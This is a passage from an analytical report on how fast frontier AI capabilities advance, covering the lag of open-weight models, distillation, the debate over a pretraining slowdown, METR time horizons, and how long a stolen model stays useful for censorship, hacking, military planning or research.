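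The new lead did not last as long. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* puts only four months between o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, and DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open-weight one. SemiAnalysis sees this as part of a repeating cycle. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). In its account, each era starts when one company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. If that is right, the lag is longest just after a breakthrough and shrinks the longer the leaders go without another.

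### How much followers depend on the leader

Followers may have caught up in 2024 partly because the leaders had shown them what to do. If so, they might slow down when there is less to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close to them, whether through original research, copying methods, or training on the leaders' outputs.

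It argues that these developers are unlikely to out-invent the leaders, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest companies also pay the best salaries. Copying works better for them. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. But even a developer who understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders can copy them too, especially open-weight developers who publish their work.

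Distillation probably helps followers most. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, which Anthropic accused in February 2026 of distilling Claude, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model.

R1's results give an idea of how much ability survives distillation. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On easier mathematics problems, the larger distilled model came within 3 percentage points of R1. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might let a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, and that the resulting models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. Followers would still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement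 learning. The Decoder suggests distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than expected from its general scores.

This supports the view that followers depend on the leader. But that dependence doesn't help a thief much if the frontier has merely stalled, because followers only have to match the copied model and can keep learning from it while it is on sale.

Catching up is harder if the leader stops releasing its best models. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies could keep these models for themselves or selected customers, so nobody else could train on the models' outputs. From outside, this might look like a slowdown, because the models on sale would stop improving. Someone who stole one of the withheld models would have something with no open equivalent, and others would have no obvious way to make one. Banerjee's exception for unreleased models that speed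 up AI research is one such case.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies' decisions. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own servers. In Epoch AI's table, Muse Spark scores 155.1, compared with 151.6 for the best open-weight model of that month, Kimi K2.6, and 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap between open and closed models would have fallen from about 8 points to about 4 without any technical progress. Baidu moved in the opposite direction, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1.

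Compute may matter more than any of this in the long run. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening.

### A lag in months or a gap in capability

People usually give the lag between frontier and open-weight models in months, which suggests that it would stay the same if progress slowed. Epoch AI describes the record as a "constant-ish lag". If open-weight models always arrive six months after the frontier models they match, a stolen model stays ahead of them for six months whether the frontier is gaining 15 points a year or 5.

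If the gap in capability stays constant, slower progress greatly lengthens the time followers need to match today's frontier. Followers who are 8 points behind and gain 15 points a year need a little over six months. If they stay 8 points behind while everyone slows to 5 points a year, they need 19 months.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, a developer with a fixed budget is 4.8 years behind the leader after ten years, and the lag is still growing, although the gap in prediction error has been shrinking since the fourth year. Reporting only the lag would make the follower look increasingly hopeless, while reporting only the error would suggest that it had nearly caught up.

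A lag in months also covers only the time open-weight developers took to match earlier closed models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. It was still unknown how long open-weight developers would take to gain those 9 points.

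Neither measure has been constant. Open-weight models were more than 20 points behind in the spring of 2023, level in the summer of 2024 and 8 points behind in early 2026, while the time they needed to match a new frontier model fell from 14 months to between four and six. The gap in months is the better guide to delays that don't depend on the speed of the frontier, such as working out a rival's method and completing a three-month training run. If followers lack chips, it is better to use the gap in points, because the shortage keeps them at a lower level however long they have known the method.

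A slowdown caused by a lack of new ideas at the frontier probably gives a thief little extra time, since followers can still copy the existing ones. If open-weight developers continued to gain 15 points a year while the frontier gained 5, they would reach the frontier in under ten months. If a worldwide chip shortage caused the slowdown instead, the thief's copy could keep its lead for much of the 19 months.

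## Whether AI progress has slowed since 2024

In late 2024, many people in the industry thought AI progress was about to slow. The debate that followed conflated three claims: that each additional unit of pretraining compute yields less improvement, that developers are no longer scaling up their pretraining runs as quickly, and that the best models are improving more slowly. Only the third would, by itself, keep a copied model close to the frontier for longer.

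Under the pretraining formula, each unit of compute yields a smaller gain than the one before. Pretraining would have hit a wall only if something else had gone wrong, such as gains falling below what the formula predicts or developers running out of the data they needed to keep following it.

### The reports of late 2024

Worries about data were already common by then. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), Kannegieter argued that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 depended on data that might not exist. He cited an estimate that developers could run out of high-quality public text around 2028, and warned that copyright lawsuits might make some of it unavailable sooner. Models can write more text, but he thought nobody knew how to make it represent the real world well enough. Experts have also left much of what they know unwritten.

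In November 2024, three news organisations reported signs of a slowdown. The Information wrote that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a competitor, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also disappointed their developers. At a research conference in December, Sutskever said that pretraining as the field knew it would end because computing power was growing but the supply of internet text was not.

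Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the reports by posting that there was no wall. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* quotes a fuller reply from Dario Amodei, who said that developers had mainly scaled up pretrained models from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning had become a new focus of scaling in 2024. Sutskever was talking about pretraining, while Altman and Amodei were talking about progress as a whole, so they could all have been right.

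Ord also wrote that the scaling laws might still hold for anyone with enough compute and data, while developers could no longer exploit them by rapidly enlarging their training runs. He suspected that developers were short of high-quality text. The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as a GPT-4-level model needs, but court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team trained on LibGen, a pirate library of copyrighted books, because the team couldn't reach GPT-4's level without LibGen.

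### What happened to pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's table of September 2026. OpenAI's o1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 142.7. Anyone who stole GPT-4.5's weights on the day of its release would have had OpenAI's largest base model, but it would already have been 5 points behind the frontier.

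Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 is partly unfair, because o1 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 wasn't, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the reports than it seemed. GPT-4.5 set the record among models without reasoning training, scoring about 8 points above the November 2024 GPT-4o and 2 points above the straight line that Epoch AI fits through the best non-reasoning models since GPT-4. The uncertainty on its score is about as large as that 2-point difference, so the score doesn't show that pretraining was doing better than before, but it gives no sign of a collapse either. OpenAI's larger problem was that reasoning training had become a way to get a bigger gain for much less money.

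DeepSeek's models show this most clearly, because the company published details of their training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek then used about 6 × 10^23 more, an increase of 18%, to turn V3 into its reasoning model, R1. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, a gain that took the best non-reasoning models about a year.

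Reinforcement learning and inference compute therefore each supplied part of the growth that had previously come from pretraining. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the amount of compute the model used on each problem.

Some developers have stopped enlarging their training runs, while others have not. Training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for two later models with what they would have used if that growth had continued from GPT-4.

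| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | At fivefold yearly growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^27 |

GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly a fifteenth of what it would have used on the old trend. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI concluded in 2025. xAI came fairly close to the trend with Grok 4, since compute grew about 3.9 times a year over the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Epoch AI guesses that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 100% to Grok 4's pretraining compute, but the pretraining alone still used about sixteen times GPT-4's total.

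These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at the top of that range, GPT-5 used less than half as much compute as Grok 4, yet it scored 3 points higher on the ECI, so the largest training run was no longer a good guide to which model was best.

### The trend in the best models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

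Epoch AI tested whether progress had changed speed, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a single straight line to their scores, then two connected lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

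A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also used two standard tests that penalise the extra complexity. The bent line scored better on both, on one of them by odds of about 13 to 1. It also scored better in 80 to 90% of random resamples of the data. The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% range for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the bend could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit just as well. If such a curve did, progress would have been speeding up all along, with no sudden change in 2024.

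Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested trend curves for AI capabilities by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, so Epoch AI separated reasoning from non-reasoning models in its later analysis. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024.

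The ECI also shows no slowdown after GPT-5, though many people saw that model as a small step and expected one. GPT-5 scores 150, and the trend line gives 150.07 for its release date. The record score rose about 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

A three-month pause in new records is weak evidence about the underlying speed of AI progress. No model broke Claude Fable 5's record in July or August, and by late August the record was about 2.5 points below the trend line fitted to models released up to June. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's page on that model. The trend line had predicted 165.3 for early September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171.

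How steady the line looks depends on how the index is built, though. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI ability, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The ECI can show which model is ahead more reliably than how far ahead it is, so gaining 15 points a year in both 2022 and 2026 doesn't necessarily mean progress was equally fast.

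A single benchmark is easier to interpret until scores approach its maximum. ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of visual puzzles whose rules the solver must infer from a few examples. Kannegieter used it in August 2024 as evidence that language models couldn't reason, since the best score was 43% and people averaged 84%. That December, o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more inference compute. In July 2026, ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 97.5% for that model. Most of the room for improvement was gone within five months of Kannegieter's article, in the same winter as the reports of a plateau, so the test could not register much progress after that, however fast models improved.

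### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure with more natural units. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results that gives a model's chance of success based on how long a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains.

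The table gives 50% horizons from METR's original set of tasks, as Epoch AI collected them.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
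| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |

The horizon doubled about every eight and a half months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then slightly faster than every four and a half months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Using its own fit, Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024.

If horizons double every four months, a year-old model can handle tasks an eighth as long as the best current model can. If they doubled every eight and a half months, it could handle tasks more than a third as long.

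The ranges widen as models improve because METR has fewer long tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2.3 hours to about 3.6, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that. The METR data therefore support an acceleration up to the end of 2025, but for most of 2026 they mainly show that models had become too capable for the test to measure reliably.

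Revenue is a cruder measure of progress, but it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Still, customers were not acting as though the models had stopped improving.

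### What METR found in late 2026

In November 2026, METR published two studies that suggest capability was still accelerating, at least on some kinds of work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. The central evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

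METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. Employees who answered informal polls thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

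There are several reasons to discount the headline figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* also reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

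Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information, saying that the details could help other developers. METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret some of that evidence. Still, all of METR's estimates are above 1, so none suggests a slowdown at Anthropic.

These results seem to conflict with the steady 14 or 15 points a year in Epoch AI's data, but the two studies cover different models. METR's data included three models that Anthropic hadn't released, whose training finished between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged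 pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

METR's second study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the time-horizon work to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

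Progress may be fast on tasks that a computer can check and much slower on others. How quickly a stolen model loses value would then depend on what its holder uses it for. A copy could fall behind newer models at programming within months but hardly fall behind at judging which research is worth doing.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown later

Some observers think the benchmarks already exaggerate progress. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is compatible with rising benchmark scores if models are getting better at well-defined problems but not yet at research. METR's results on designing tests suggest the same pattern, though they come from a small part of one study.

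Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a more basic objection. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Even if the current approach has this limit, models could improve fast enough before reaching it that a fixed model would still go out of date every few months.

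Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, objects that the acceleration may be temporary because developers have been scaling up expensive new methods from a very small base and can't keep doing so for long. He adds that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers real help, so AI-assisted research can't explain the change in 2024.

Toby Ord has similar doubts, because large increases in reinforcement learning become expensive once it costs as much as pretraining. If Epoch AI's guess about Grok 4 is right, xAI was already spending 10% to 100% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining in July 2025. Yet the best models improved as fast over the next year as over the previous one, so either developers found more efficient methods or they had not yet reached the limit. Ord expected noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards, so progress in 2026 cannot refute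 his forecast.

Chips, electricity and money also limit how fast training compute can grow. At the rate of hardware improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume, fivefold yearly growth in training compute requires spending to grow about 3.6 times every year. If a training run cost $500 million in 2025, its equivalent in 2029 would cost about $81 billion. Only a few companies could pay for that, and they would also need enough power stations and chip factories to supply it. Growth in training compute will slow well before then unless AI revenue can fund construction on a scale with few precedents.

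Bengio and colleagues write that progress before 2030 could slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, for example, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data at Anthropic and saw none that would stop progress over the following year. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion from the published version.

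### How long models have held the lead

Epoch AI's table also shows how long each model stayed the best. GPT-4 kept the record for almost a year after March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models set a new record, and the median time at the top was 48 days. In nine of the 17 cases, the lead passed from one company to another, and in the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another.

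The exact count depends on small differences. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5's record by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. A model that has just lost the record is also barely worse than the new leader, so someone who has a copy learns more from how long the model stayed within 5 points of the best score, the tolerance used in the earlier examples.

| Model | Release | Days with the record | Days within 5 points of the record |
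|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 | 548 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 | 84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 104 | 233 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 55 | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 | 107 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 56 | 133 |

Of the 17 record-setters, 14 had fallen more than 5 points behind by the end of August 2026, after a median of about 128 days. For a frontier that gains 15 points a year, the formula for time near the frontier gives about 122 days, which is close to the median. Individual models vary a great deal. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 5.07 points more than GPT-5, and if it had scored a tenth of a point less, GPT-5 would have stayed within 5 points of the record for 182 days instead of 126. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the record and fell more than 5 points behind on the same day, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

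GPT-4 stayed current for 18 months because the frontier barely moved in its first year. A capability slowdown extends the useful life of a fixed model in this way, but this one ended just before reports of a pretraining plateau appeared. The people who expected pretraining to disappoint were at least partly right, but copies of models still went out of date faster.

The trend for non-reasoning models gives a rough idea of how fast models would have improved if nothing had replaced pretraining as the main source of gains. At 6 points a year, a stolen copy of a frontier model would stay within 5 points of the frontier for ten months, so a thief who needed three months to get it running would have seven months of use. At the 14 points a year that reasoning models actually gained, the same thief would have five or six weeks.

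Even that may be too generous, because Epoch AI can score only the models it has access to, and companies keep some frontier models to themselves. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, as METR estimates for all developers, the frontier is gaining about 21 points a year. The copy would then fall 5 points behind in less than three months, before the thief had it working.

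## Which uses depend on having a model close to the best

A copy that falls 5 points behind the frontier within three months may still do everything its holder wants. How far behind it can fall and still be good enough depends on whether extra ability keeps helping with the holder's task and whether the holder has opponents who are getting better models.

### Measures with and without a limit

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) study when extra ability stops making a difference. Three of them also wrote *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which argued that developers on a fixed budget converge on the leader. That argument was mainly about prediction error, while the newer paper covers measures of performance in general.

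Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code each time it has done work that would take a human a few hours, and wants the code to be right as often as possible. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so as models improve, this engineer sees less and less difference between the most expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can do with a tolerable number of errors. Task length has no upper limit, so the most expensive model keeps its advantage for this engineer.

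To state this exactly, let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer trains it with effective compute C. Two developers start with C0. One multiplies its effective compute by a each year and the other by a larger number, b. The paper calls a measure "meek" if, whatever a and b are (as long as both exceed 1),

P(b^t C0) - P(a^t C0) → 0 as t increases

and "mighty" if a gap persists. Any measure that rises smoothly with compute and has an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same level. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

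P(C) / log log C → 0 as C increases

(The proof also assumes that the measure's growth relative to log log C eventually settles into rising or falling, without swinging back and forth.)

The double logarithm is needed because the gap still grows with a single one. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log a + log C0 and t log b + log C0, which move further apart every year. If we take the logarithm again, the difference settles at log(log b / log a). With the yearly growth factors in *Meek Models*, a = 3.92 and b = 14, that is about 0.66. On a measure that grows faster than log log C, the gap keeps widening.

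Raising compute, C, from 10^25 to 10^50 operations adds only 0.69 to log log C. Very few useful measures could grow more slowly than log log C without having a limit, so the practical question is usually whether the measure has a limit.

Whether a use depends on having a model close to the best can depend on how people measure the ability involved. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one point on a test, but it makes only a tenth as many mistakes. Someone satisfied with 99% accuracy has little use for the better model, while someone who wants ten times fewer mistakes each time always has a use for a better one.

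### What changes when the model is fixed

The convergence result assumes that both developers' compute keeps growing, so it doesn't apply to a copied file. As with prediction error, the gap between the copy and the best model on any measure with a limit grows until it equals the copy's distance from that limit, then stays there.

Whether that maximum matters depends on how close the copy already was to the limit. Suppose a copied model has a 50% time horizon of four hours. Fogelson and colleagues use a curve based on METR's data in which the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so this model completes 80% of 48-minute tasks. The table applies the same curve to other tasks and compares the copy with the frontier a year later.

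| Length of task | Copy's success rate | Frontier after a year, doubling every 4 months | Frontier after a year, doubling every 12 months | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% | over 99% | 98% | 3 points |
| 1 hour | 77% | 95% | 86% | 23 points |
| 32 hours | 14% | 50% | 23% | 86 points |

On four-minute tasks, the copy can't fall more than 3 points behind at any pace of progress. On one-hour tasks, slower progress halves the gap after a year, from 18 points to 9, but the gap keeps growing. After five years of doubling every 12 months, it is about 22 points, almost the maximum.

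The gap in task length between a copied model and the best model can grow without limit. If the length of task the best model can handle doubles every 4 months, a year-old copy of the best model can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the current best can. If it doubles every 12 months, the copy can handle tasks half as long after one year and an eighth as long after three. If both start at four hours, the best model reaches 256 hours after two years in the fast case and 16 in the slow case, while the copy stays at four.

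A holder who trains new models does better than one who only keeps the weights. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fixed budget advances at about 55% of the frontier's speed. If the frontier's horizon doubles every four months, a developer who started level with the copy would reach a horizon of about twelve and a half hours after a year. That assumes the developer can use the industry's better methods and chips.

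Using more inference compute probably wouldn't close the gap either. According to the paper, extra inference compute has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, even though the measure has no limit in theory.

### Opponents who also improve

A chess program on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. It can still do so after better programs come out, but it would lose to them. A fixed model can therefore stay good enough against people while becoming useless against better models.

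The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players, shows how quickly this can happen. In it,

chance of winning = own strength / (own strength + opponent's strength)

If a copied model has strength 9 and the opponent has strength 1, the copy wins 90% of the time. If the opponent's strength doubles every year, the copy wins 82% of the time after one year, 69% after two and 53% after three. If it doubles every four months, the copy's win rate falls to 53% after one year. The decline depends on the opponent's rate of progress, which may be faster or slower than the frontier's.

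Some contests reward only the best competitor. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. A fixed copy becomes worthless for this purpose as soon as someone enters a slightly better model, even if both are near the limit of the test. Pilz and colleagues expect small advantages to bring similarly large rewards in algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster program can take the profit, and in law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument.

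### Uses that need only a fixed level of ability

A government might use a stolen model to control its population, attack its rivals or develop new technology. Some of these uses depend much more than others on having a model close to the best.

Censorship probably depends least on having a model close to the best. Pilz and colleagues use content filters as an example of a practical ceiling, because even a weak language model may catch most harmful phrases, so a better one adds little. Their example is about harmful content, but a filter for political criticism would work the same way. People would invent new slang to get past it, and the censor could then add the slang to the model's instructions or train the model a little further.

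Sorting intercepted messages probably also needs only a fixed level of ability, though this is a judgment and not a published finding. A model that can reliably pick out messages about a planned protest can still do so after someone builds a more capable model. The number of messages matters more, because each one adds to the cost. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, reading a billion 50-token messages a day would cost $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. A security service would therefore have more reason to replace the copy with a model that is cheaper to run than with a more capable one.

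Harmful uses can also have a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm may come from a model gaining one particular ability, such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. A copy with that ability stays dangerous however much better the newest models become. They add that other aspects of misuse may have no limit, including the number of targets, the speed of an attack and how well it adapts to active defenders. The number of targets depends largely on how many chips the attacker has.

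For all these uses, slower frontier progress does little to prolong the stolen copy's usefulness, because that usefulness wasn't declining. The copy could still lose its advantage over other models, because a government that needs only a fixed level of ability may soon be able to download a model that has it. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that an ability which first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

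### Hacking

A model's usefulness for hacking depends partly on what the defender has. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that keeping pace with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience over the following decade. It also predicts a divide between systems that keep pace and a large number that remain more vulnerable.

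Firefox is an example of a system that kept pace. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the browser's developers fixed 22 security flaws they had found with Claude Opus 4.6, and then fixed 271 they had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a single release in April 2026. The updated browser probably no longer had many of the flaws that an attacker could have found with a stolen copy of Opus 4.6.

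The two numbers don't show how much better Mythos was, because Mozilla doesn't say whether it put the same effort into both searches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Either way, the attacker's job is harder because Mozilla has removed the flaws.

Mozilla also writes that "the defects are finite", and expects defenders to become able to find them all. If so, once nobody can find another flaw in a given version of a program, the newest model is no more useful to an attacker than an older one. But developers keep adding code, and Mozilla warns that programs written with AI could become too complex for people to understand.

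Attackers can also choose targets that fall behind on security. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that many systems remain unpatched for months or years. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google found in November that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

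The holder of an old copy may therefore not need it to find flaws. Defenders find flaws with newer models and publish patches, and the holder can use the old copy to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. Progress at the frontier might even help the holder attack these targets by producing more patches to work from. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts Microsoft's security fixes in 2026 at more than 5,100 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. However, most flaws never lead to a known attack. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws recorded in the public catalogue over the same period, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers had used.

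Intelligence agencies often prefer flaws that nobody else knows about, and whether a flaw stays secret depends more on how good everyone else's models are. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, told users they had seen several cases of a researcher independently discovering a flaw that AI tools had already found. Such rediscoveries should become more common as more people get better models. Even so, a secret flaw can remain useful for a while. Help Net Security also reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix was available.

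### Military planning and research

No source here measures how much military planning depends on having a frontier model, so how to classify it is a judgment. Scheduling transport and translating captured documents require a certain level of ability. Choosing a plan that an enemy won't anticipate is closer to the chess example, because the enemy can use its own model to prepare. An old copy might remain useful for years against an enemy without comparable AI, but only for months against one with access to a frontier model.

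Original research probably depends most on having a leading model, though this too is a judgment. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers who spend most on compute to discover new capabilities first, and whoever makes a discovery second often benefits less from it. In AI research the disadvantage can grow, because a better model may help its owner produce the next one sooner. A government that only wants to reproduce something others have built needs a fixed level of help and may get it from an old copy of a model.

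| Use | What the copy has to keep up with | Does slower frontier progress keep it useful for longer? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censoring text | nothing, once it is good enough | hardly | Pilz and colleagues |
| Sorting intercepted messages | nothing, once it is good enough | hardly | judgment |
| Helping a novice past a known obstacle | nothing, once it is good enough | hardly | Fogelson and colleagues |
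| Hacking systems that install fixes late | mostly nothing | hardly | IAPS, partly judgment |
| Hacking well-defended systems | defenders' models | yes, if defenders' models also improve more slowly | NCSC, Mozilla |
| Planning against a capable enemy | the enemy's models | yes, if the enemy's models also improve more slowly | judgment |
| Original research | the frontier | yes | judgment |

### How slower progress affects defenders

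If an old copy can still do harm, the people it threatens need time to prepare. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for what Heim and Pilz call the critical period, the time before a new dangerous capability becomes widely available. During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can strengthen power grids and hospitals against hacking, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from an attack. (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had proposed a general framework for this kind of preparation in 2024.)

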